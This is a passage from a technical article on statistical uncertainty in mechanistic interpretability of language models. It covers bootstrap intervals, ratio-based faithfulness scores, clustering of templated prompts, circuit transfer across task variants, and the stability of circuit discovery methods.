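This gives an interval of about −4.5 to +2.5 points, close to the formula's −4.7 to +2.7. The result depends on keeping both models' answers together in one record, because resampling each model's answers separately would lose the pairing and widen the interval to about −7 to +5 points.

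The bootstrap is useful because you can calculate any score in step 3, including one with no standard error formula. The resampling must still match how the data arose. If several prompts share a template or a source, for example, you have to resample whole groups of prompts. Resampling the test results also leaves the explanation fixed, so the interval does not account for the chance that other discovery data would have led to a different circuit.

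### Where the bootstrap breaks

A bootstrap resample can contain only examples from the original sample. If all 50 prompts show agreement, every resample does too, and the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The exact interval for the same data starts at 92.9%. With 148 agreements out of 150, the bootstrap gives 96.7% to 100%, and its lower limit is more than a percentage point too high.

For a simple average, the spread of the resampled averages is almost exactly the usual standard error, which is why the first two rows of Arawjo's coverage table are nearly identical. More resamples do not help, because they make the percentiles more stable but still come from the same few prompts. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for every interval, and coverage was still well below target on small tests.

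Refined versions of the bootstrap only partly fix the problem. The BCa bootstrap adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. In Arawjo's tests on right-or-wrong data, its coverage was 67.8% with 15 examples and 92.9% with 100. The studentised bootstrap, which rescales each resample by its own standard error, had coverage of 59.8% and 87.5% at the same sizes. On paired right-or-wrong data, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage even with 100 examples. Arawjo advises against using any bootstrap interval with fewer than 100 examples.

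Skewed scores cause the same problem even without perfect agreement. In the earlier example, 2% of prompts had a KL divergence of 1 and the rest 0.01, so 36% of samples of 50 would contain only low values. Every resample of such a sample averages 0.01, although the true average is 0.03. About 6% of samples would contain exactly three high-divergence prompts and average 0.07. Resampling 50 low values cannot reveal that high ones exist, so it helps to list the largest individual divergences next to the average and say how many prompts produced them.

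If the score has upper and lower bounds, as a probability does, the *logit-t interval* is a better choice. It converts the scores to an unbounded scale, calculates an interval there, and converts that interval back. On continuous scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo found that its coverage was 95.4% with 15 examples and 95.1% with 100, compared with 86.2% and 94.0% for the percentile bootstrap. Logit differences and KL divergence have no upper bound, so the method does not apply to them directly.

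Anglin proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. In simulations with true rates from 50% to 95%, this brought coverage to 95% or above at every sample size shown. Anglin did not test higher true rates. For 50 agreements out of 50, the method gives an interval of 94.2% to 100%. This is far better than the zero-width interval from the unmodified bootstrap, but its lower bound is still higher than the exact method's.

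A conclusion can hold even when its interval is somewhat too narrow. Mao and colleagues used the bootstrap to test whether the features in a circuit affect the model's output. On 60 held-out examples per stage, they switched off ten circuit features and compared the change in the top token's probability with the change from switching off ten random features. For the smallest model, the gap between the two changes was 0.259 when the model managed its memory store (95% interval 0.198 to 0.321) and 0.004 when it wrote a fact (−0.003 to 0.011). If both intervals were a fifth too narrow, correcting them would still leave the first far from zero and the second including zero.

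### When the score is a ratio

Reliable error bars are harder to get for ratios, because a small change in the denominator can produce a huge change in the score. Bowyer and colleagues compared two models by their *odds ratio*, which divides one model's odds of being right by the other's. Some of their bootstrap intervals were about $10^{14}$ wide, because a model that gets nearly everything right in a resample has enormous odds. The problem is less severe for the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error into one ratio. Anglin tested samples of between 30 and 100 texts, of which a tenth belonged to the category of interest, and found that ordinary bootstrap intervals rarely reached 90% coverage.

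Normalised faithfulness, the usual score for circuits, is also a ratio. For each prompt $i$, let $N_i$ be the circuit's score minus the ablated model's, and let $D_i$ be the full model's score minus the ablated model's. Faithfulness is $f=\bar N/\bar D$, the average of one divided by the average of the other. As long as the denominator is well away from zero, its standard error is approximately

$$SE(f)\approx\frac{\mathrm{sd}(N_i-f\,D_i)}{\sqrt n\,|\bar D|}$$

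The numerator measures how far the circuit departs from a constant share of the full model's effect on each prompt. Suppose its standard deviation is 1 logit and there are 200 prompts. The standard error of faithfulness is then 2.4 percentage points if the full model beats the ablated one by 3 logits on average, 7.1 points if the gap is 1 logit, and 71 points if it is 0.1 logits. With a gap of 0.1, the formula itself is also unreliable. If $D_i$ has a standard deviation of 2 logits, its average over 200 prompts has a standard error of 0.14, so another sample could easily make the denominator negative.

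### Noise floors measured on real circuits

Rai and colleagues measured this variation on circuits for several tasks and models. They drew two bootstrap resamples of each 200-prompt test set and recorded the absolute difference in the circuit's faithfulness between them. They repeated this for 2,000 pairs and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. Two scores for the same circuit would differ by less than this floor 95% of the time.

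The floor applies to the difference between two noisy scores, so it is larger than the error bar on one score. If the scores are roughly normal, dividing the floor by $\sqrt2$ gives the half-width of a 95% interval for one score, shown in the last column.

| Case | Noise floor | Approximate 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, Llama-3.1-8B, five variants | 1.3 to 3.1 points | ±0.9 to ±2.2 points |
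| Median of all 49 circuits analysed | 5.6 points | ±4.0 points |
| Entity binding, Qwen2.5-7B, noisiest variant analysed | 21.9 points | ±15 points |
| Entity binding with coloured boxes, Qwen2.5-7B | about 122 points | not meaningful |

In entity binding, the model reads which object is in each box and must then name the contents of one box. All these test sets had 200 prompts, yet their error bars differed by a factor of more than ten. A rule such as "use at least 200 prompts" therefore cannot guarantee a given precision for normalised faithfulness.

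In the coloured-box case, the model with every circuit component ablated scored almost the same as the full model, so the denominator was close to zero. The circuit found on that variant scored 57%, while the cross-variant score was 249%. Rai and colleagues were right to leave the pair out of their analysis, because with a denominator that small there is hardly any measured effect for a circuit to recover.

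They used the floors to decide whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. A transfer counted as a failure only if the transferred circuit's faithfulness fell below that of the circuit found on the target variant by more than the larger of the two variants' floors. This guards against calling noise a failure, but the test presumes no difference, so it can miss real losses when scores are noisy. On the noisiest variant, a circuit could lose 20 points of faithfulness and still count as transferring. Since both circuits ran on the same target prompts, it would be more direct to resample those prompts, keeping both circuits' scores for each prompt together, and report an interval for the shortfall.

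For a single circuit, researchers can avoid dividing by an uncertain number. The earlier rearrangement tested whether a circuit recovers more than 90% of the full model's performance by averaging a difference over prompts. Repeating that test for every possible percentage gives an interval, a procedure that statisticians call *Fieller's method*. It keeps every value of $f$ for which

$$\left|\bar N-f\,\bar D\right|\le 1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(N_i-f\,D_i)}{\sqrt n}$$

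If the denominator is many standard errors from zero, the result is close to the usual interval. If it is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the values that pass either cover the whole number line or form two separate ranges, one extending to infinity in each direction. This is correct, because the data then cannot bound the ratio. The method still assumes that each average is approximately normal, so a few extreme prompts in a small sample can make the result inaccurate.

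A paper that reports normalised faithfulness should also give the average scores of the circuit, the full model and the ablated model in logits, along with the standard error of the denominator, which is the full model's score minus the ablated model's. If the denominator is not clearly different from zero, the paper should leave out the percentage and report the difference in logits between the circuit and the full model, with its own interval.

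## When do a thousand prompts count as far fewer?

The standard errors and intervals so far assume that each prompt is an independent draw. Researchers who study narrow tasks usually generate their prompts from a few templates, as in IOI. Generating a thousand prompts this way takes hardly more work than generating a hundred, but prompts from the same template resemble one another. If a circuit handles one template badly, it will probably fail on many prompts from that template, and the fiftieth failure adds little information beyond the first few.

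### Effective sample size

The *sampling unit* is whatever the researchers draw independently. If they want to generalise to other templates, the unit is the template, and the prompts that share a template form a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation* is the correlation between the scores on two prompts from the same template. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between templates. At 0, knowing the template doesn't help predict the score, and at 1, all prompts from a template get the same score.

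Suppose there are $G$ templates with $m$ prompts each, and the score on a single prompt has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\rho$ is now the intraclass correlation rather than churn, and $m$ is the number of prompts per template rather than the margin. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor, and as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, it grows with the size of the clusters, so even a weak correlation can matter a great deal when clusters are large. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information.

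With 1,000 prompts from 20 templates and a within-template correlation of $\rho=0.2$, the design effect is $1+49\times0.2=10.8$, and the effective sample size is 93. The standard error of a 90% accuracy rises from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A correlation of 0.2 does not require extreme differences between templates. It would be about that high for a circuit that got 97% of prompts right on 16 of the templates and 63% on the other four.

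| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 20 | 50 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 5 | 200 | 40.8 | 25 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed $G/\rho$, however many prompts the researchers generate. With 20 templates and $\rho=0.2$, the limit is 100, and ten thousand prompts would count as about 99 independent ones.

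When researchers compare a replacement with the full model, they should use the correlation between per-prompt differences within a template. This may be lower than the correlation for accuracy, because the difficulty of a template that is hard for both models cancels out. If it is still 0.2, no number of prompts from 20 templates can match the roughly 240 independent prompts needed to show equivalence within 5 points at 7% churn. That would take about 67 templates with ten prompts each, and at least 48 templates however many prompts each one has.

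### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula needs equal clusters and a value for $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for language-model tests, which need neither. For the net difference, with $D_i$ as the replacement's score on prompt $i$ minus the full model's and $c$ running over the templates, the formula is

$$SE=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2}$$

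The inner sum adds a template's deviations from the overall average before squaring the total, so deviations in the same direction accumulate and those in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose the 200 invented prompts came from ten templates with 20 prompts each. If the 14 prompts that only one of the models gets right are scattered at random over the templates, the clustered standard error will usually be close to the earlier 1.9 points. If all eight losses instead fall in one template and all six gains in another, the accuracies and the churn stay the same, but the clustered standard error rises to 5.0 points. On 40% of the prompts in the first of those templates, the full model is right and the replacement is wrong, and nobody knows how common such templates are.

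Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the squared ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
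| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. MGSM is closest to a templated task, since each of its clusters is the same problem worded differently.

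Prompts from different templates can also share names, as IOI prompts do, and a circuit may do badly on a particular name in every template. *Two-way clustering* accounts for both shared templates and shared names. MacKinnon and colleagues give the calculation, which adds the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by name, then subtracts the variance clustered by the combination of the two to avoid double counting. They warn that the theory is less settled than for one-way clustering.

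The *cluster bootstrap* is the resampling version, which draws whole templates instead of single prompts.

### Why both methods need many templates

Both methods estimate the variation between templates from the templates in the sample, so with ten templates the sample size for that estimate is ten. The normal approximation has to hold for the template totals, and a large number of prompts is not enough to ensure that it does. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) found that with 5 to 30 clusters (here, templates), standard tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have a true rate of 10%. The problem tends to be worse when a few clusters are much larger than the rest.

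Replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from the $t$ distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.26 for ten templates and 2.78 for five, partly corrects the problem. For the invented prompts whose losses and gains fall in two templates, this method gives a 90% interval from −10.1 to +8.1 points, compared with −4.1 to +2.1 when the prompts are treated as independent.

Both methods fail when there is only one template. The clustered standard error is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. The bootstrap draws the same template every time, so its interval has zero width.

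In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how quickly the intervals deteriorate. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics templates filled in with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer 20 versions of each of 250 templates, then repeatedly drew 100 problems from the pool, varying how many templates they came from.

| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
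|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. The top row looks slightly too good because its 100 templates came from a pool of only 250, so the draws overlap more than they would with an unlimited pool. With an intraclass correlation of about 0.74, 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. Doubling the versions per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

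Correlations can be lower. On SWE-bench Verified, where AI systems repair faults in 12 software projects, the median share of variance due to differences between projects was 0.034. Even so, the coverage of the cluster bootstrap's confidence intervals fell to 53% when 40 tasks came from two projects and to zero when they came from one.

Qiu corrects the usual interval by estimating $\rho$ from other data and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated samples, but the mathematics pilot was reliable only with problems from at least 15 sources. The correction also worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

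Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. In their simulations, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, and clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. But the simulated data came from the model the method assumes, as it did for their uniform prior for independent questions. For a task with generated prompts, writing more templates is safer than either correction.

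### When is a correction necessary?

Standard errors do not always need to be corrected for clustering. Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) that the decision depends on how the sample relates to the population. If researchers sampled some clusters from a larger population, the correction is justified because the population contains clusters they did not see. Comparing the corrected and uncorrected errors cannot show whether the correction is appropriate, because even an inappropriate correction can change the result.

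The standard error for the thousand prompts from 20 templates therefore depends on the claim. It is 3.1 points for a claim about templates of this kind in general. For a claim about just these 20, it is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n}$, or 0.85 points, because variation between templates adds no error when each supplies exactly 50 prompts. The earlier calculations for IOI treated prompts as independent, which is right for a claim about the rule that generates them from 15 fixed templates.

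More prompts from the same templates make a claim about those templates more precise, but they do not extend it to other templates. A circuit could score 100% on a million prompts from one template and fail on another.

### Simplified models outside their home distribution

In an early demonstration, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep, and tested whether each model closed the right bracket. To simplify the layer that finds the matching bracket, they then compressed the vectors that determine where that layer attends.

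With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns it diverged considerably from the original, which still got almost everything right. The test sets for new patterns and deeper nesting had 20,000 strings each, so sampling error was negligible.

Another simplification put all of the layer's attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Unlike the compression, this change used no data, so a simplification can stop matching the original outside the training distribution even if nobody fitted it to that distribution. Matching the original on one test of generalisation also does not guarantee matching it on another.

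Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java made no discernible difference. For names that had already appeared in the code, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. The models were small and had only one component simplified at a time, so a whole circuit in a larger model might behave differently.

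### Circuits on neighbouring variants

Rai and colleagues tested whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven of IOI, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of completing a repeated sequence. Each variant keeps the task but changes its complexity, wording or subject matter, for example by adding a third person to IOI or replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

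For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. They then tested that circuit on the other variants that differed in the same respect and compared each transfer result with the noise floor.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
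| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, though a circuit from one variant worked on a neighbouring one in 172 of 272 transfers (63%). Neither rate is a good estimate for tasks in general, because the pairs are themselves clustered. They reuse the same 32 variants, and three-quarters of them come from entity binding. None of the seven pairs for IOI in GPT-2 small transferred both ways.

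The most striking failure comes from a very small change to the prompt. In one set of variants, every prompt lists eight objects in eight lettered boxes and then asks what one box contains. The variants differ only in which position in the list the question asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The full model answered 96% to 99% of questions correctly at the three positions for which Rai and colleagues list its accuracy. Testing the circuit on more first-box questions would have confirmed the 0.93 without revealing this drop.

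A failed transfer does not prove that the model uses two separate mechanisms. A circuit limited to 5% of the connections may leave out parts that matter only for the other variant, and another discovery sample could have produced a somewhat different circuit. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%, which suggests a gradual change.

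Finding a circuit on a mixture of variants would probably improve its coverage, but might not produce a single explanation. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks, addition and entity binding. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the single-task circuits, so it looks like a combination of two mechanisms. A good score across many templates is therefore evidence of wide coverage, but the circuit may contain several mechanisms.

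### What if the task is exactly one template?

A researcher can answer this objection by defining the task as a single template. Experimenters in every field fix their conditions, and a precise result about one sentence frame may be more useful than a vague one about language. Abadie and colleagues' argument supports this: if the population contains no other templates, the sample leaves none out, and a thousand random prompts count as a thousand. The researcher may even be able to avoid sampling error by running every possible prompt, since a template with two slots and a list of 100 names has only 9,900 ordered pairs of different names.

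The remaining claim is that the circuit matches the model's behaviour to within the stated margin on this sentence frame with these names. That is enough to show that these components can produce the behaviour on some inputs, or to compare two methods of finding circuits. It does not support a title such as "how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects", or a prediction about the same sentence in the passive. The definition also has to specify every detail that might matter. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, "one template" would have included all eight box positions, and averaging over them could have hidden the difference between 0.93 and 0.27.

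To support a claim beyond the templates tested, a study needs to state the source of its templates, sample from that source at random, and hold out whole templates from discovery. Rewordings of a discovery template do not count as new. In Qiu's first analysis, most of the original problems behind the pilot templates also appeared in the held-out data at another difficulty level, so Qiu had to split the data again, this time by original problem.

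The sample size is then the number of templates. If a circuit passes on all of 20 randomly chosen held-out templates, the researchers can be 95% confident that it would pass on at least 86% of templates from that source ($0.05^{1/20}$). Raising the 86% to 95% takes 59 templates without a failure. Prompts that are easy to generate are still useful, because each template needs enough of them to show clearly whether the circuit passes.

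No source of templates covers every way of posing a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that rephrasing a prompt can activate a largely different circuit, and it treats the space of possible templates as effectively unbounded. If a language model wrote the 59 templates, the result applies to the kinds of sentence that model writes when given the same instructions.

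## How much does the explanation depend on the data used to find it?

A held-out test evaluates one fixed explanation. If a circuit agrees with the full model on 93% of 200 new prompts, that is good evidence about that circuit, but it doesn't show whether another discovery set drawn from the same templates would have produced the same circuit. Testing on more held-out prompts wouldn't show this either, because it requires repeating the discovery on other data and comparing the results.

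### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate calculated from a sample. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt $x$, replace the value that passes along a connection $e$ with its value on an altered prompt $x'$, and record how much the model's score $Y$ changes:

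$$S_e(x,x')=Y\big(x,\,a_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,\,a_e(x)\big)$$

2. Average this effect over the discovery set. The result is an estimate of $\mu_e=\mathbb{E}[S_e(x,x')]$, the connection's average effect over the whole task.
3. Apply a selection rule to the averages, such as keeping a fixed number of connections with the largest effects.

The first step is exact for any one pair of prompts, but the effect varies between pairs. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. The exact calculation is slow because it takes two passes through the network for each of 32,491 connections on every prompt, so most researchers use an approximation called *edge attribution patching* (EAP). EAP multiplies the change in a connection's value by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to that value. With EAP, the standard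 deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging reduces this noise, but small errors can still change which connections are selected. Suppose only one of two connections can fill the last place in a circuit. One has a true average effect 5% larger than the other's, and each effect has a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean. If the two vary independently, the weaker connection is selected 37% of the time with 100 discovery prompts, 14% with 1,000 and almost never with 10,000. If their true effects were equal, each would have a 50% chance of being selected however large the sample.

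### A hundred resamples of the discovery set

Méloux and colleagues measured the instability with the bootstrap. They drew 100 resamples of each discovery set and repeated the whole search on each, using EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

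They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The last column below gives the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's. It is defined as an average over the discovery data, so it is not a held-out score.

| Task | Model | Average overlap | Disagreement with the full model |
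|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |

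The average overlap is 0.56. Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their connections at that overlap, and half at an overlap of 0.33. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an average overlap above 0.8 to be called stable. Only one of the eight cases meets that threshold.

A fixed overlap threshold is harder for small circuits to pass. With the default settings, the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had seven connections, and replacing one of them lowers the overlap to 0.75. A circuit of 100 connections could have 11 replaced and still pass.

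Half of the circuits in the table are also poor explanations. If a circuit disagrees with the full model on two prompts out of three, its instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour. GPT-2 small is a fairer test. Its subject–verb agreement circuit was the same in every resample, while its IOI circuits shared about 80% of their connections. The greater-than circuits in the Llama models are the most worrying, because they matched the full model on 79% of prompts and still changed a great deal between resamples.

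Average overlap was higher for discovery on fresh datasets (0.79) and on paraphrased prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. That is doubtful, because a bootstrap resample is meant to vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. Disagreement for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI also fell from 66% to 15%, too large a drop to come from a new sample alone. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the amount of data or the size of the circuits.

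The choice of discovery data also adds uncertainty to the score. For GPT-2 small on IOI, disagreement averaged 11% across the resamples, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Testing one fixed circuit on 200 prompts would give a standard error of 2.2 points. If the two sources of error were independent, together they would give 3.5 points, which is the relevant figure for a claim about how good a circuit this method typically finds. The 2.7 points may include some test noise if each circuit was scored on its own resample.

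### What a better scoring method can fix

Wu and colleagues call this kind of instability *resampling variance*, and they trace part of it to the way EAP-IG scores connections. Moving from the altered prompt to the original in $K$ equal steps changes a connection's activation from $a^0$ to $a^K$. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step:

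$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}}=\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_k,\qquad I_{\text{CEAP}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Here $M$ is the score on the task. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 at the start of the first step and 5 at the start of the second. EAP-IG treats the activation as if it had risen equally in both steps, so it gives the connection a score of 1 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5, or 3. CEAP uses the actual rise in each step, so it gives 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1, or 1.4.

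Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, the kind of score CEAP uses always ranks the branches by how much overwriting each one changes the output, which EAP-IG's score does not always do. A real network is not a sum of separate branches, so they also tested CEAP on four models and the same three tasks. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found from each sample. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and were about equally faithful. Four circuits give only six pairwise overlaps, which are not independent, so a small gain in any one comparison could be due to chance.

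Better scoring does not remove *rephrasing variance*, the tendency of different templates to activate different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases may not contradict this, because they did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. They also averaged effects over the whole dataset before selecting connections, which can hide differences between prompts.

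Training a model to use fewer nonzero weights did not clearly help either. The circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did those for unrelated tasks. The model may therefore have been reusing the same components for several purposes.

### Why single prompts can have terrible scores

*Sample-wise variance* means that a circuit's faithfulness is good on average but varies widely between prompts. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on a prompt as $|1-Q_C/Q_M|$, where $Q_M$ is the change in the full model's score between the altered prompt and the original, and $Q_C$ is the same change for the circuit. Most prompts from one subject–verb template had low values, but one reached about 20. The circuit was found using that prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts did not cause the high value. On the same prompt, unfaithfulness was only 0.27 for a circuit of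 31 connections and rose as high as 80 with more connections.

They regard this variance as largely benign, because the worst values occur where $Q_M$ is close to zero. Suppose the full model's score changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The gap is only 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20. On a prompt where the full model's score changes by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.4, the gap is twice as large, but unfaithfulness is 0.5. Across prompts, they found that larger effects tended to go with lower unfaithfulness and larger gaps.

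However, part of the problem is real. When a prompt has a large effect on the model, the most important connections account for most of it. Smaller effects are spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of them. A high score on a single prompt can also reflect a large error, so it is worth checking the gap in logits or probabilities before dismissing the score.

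### Different circuits that work equally well

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits were versions of the same mechanism, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that they often are. Their main task is copying. The model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C, and should supply D. They used ACDC, a search that removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set amount. They ran it three times under each of five conditions for each of five models from the open Pythia family, which produced 75 circuits. Four conditions each used tokens from a different frequency range, and the fifth used a mixture.

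Every run used newly generated sequences. The table compares runs under the same condition. In the last column, 1 means a circuit did as well on another run's test prompts as on those from its own run.

| Model | Discovery prompts per run | Average overlap | Relative accuracy on another run's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 256 | 0.795 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.589 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 0.446 | 0.999 |
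| Pythia-1B | 96 | 0.478 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64 | 0.385 | 1.017 |

The circuits changed from run to run, but their accuracy carried over almost perfectly. Larger models had less stable circuits, but they also had fewer discovery prompts, because the search used a single batch and larger models left less memory for it. The table therefore cannot show how much of the instability comes from model size.

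Circuits for different frequency ranges overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated runs within a range, by 0.013 to 0.032. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one range to those found in all five conditions, accuracy on the other ranges rose 81% to 97% as much as on the original range. The lower overlap therefore isn't good evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions were almost as accurate as a full circuit.

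They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. In those six networks, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

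That is good evidence against separate circuits for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence that all the circuits compute the answer in the same way, because two different methods can be equally accurate. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies were 88% to 96%, and at those accuracies two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% to 93% of prompts. The agreement on individual prompts therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the similar accuracies.

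Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why circuits differ. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may reproduce the behaviour equally well, or the network may contain several independent routes to the answer. Their results support the first two and leave the third open. More discovery data would make the search more stable, but the choice between equally good circuits would still be arbitrary.

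Their power analysis found that a comparison needs two to five extractions per condition to detect differences in overlap this small. Each extraction is a complete run of the search, here on 64 to 256 prompts. Three extractions gave at least 89% power in four of the five models, and the paper recommends at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

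In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the components that a search selects reliably. They run the search on many random subsamples of the discovery set, each made by deleting each example with probability $p$. A component goes into the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, after allowing for the limited number of runs. If the search neither selects nor rejects a component that consistently, the method abstains and leaves it out.

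This gives a guarantee against changes to the discovery set. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. A subsample that happens to delete all $r$ of them is unaffected, and the probability of that is $p^r$, so the changes can alter a component's selection rate by at most $1-p^r$. A component with a rate above $\tau$ therefore keeps a majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$. The largest $r$ that satisfies this is

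$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

For IOI, with $p=0.95$ and $\tau=0.9$, the guarantee covers any nine changes to a discovery set of 100 prompts, but not a fresh sample, which would replace all 100.

The proof is also slightly weaker than the theorem that a certified component stays certified. It shows only that the component keeps a majority. In the image experiments, where $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95, one changed picture could lower a selection rate from 96% to 56%. The component would still have a majority, but the method would abstain and the circuit would change.

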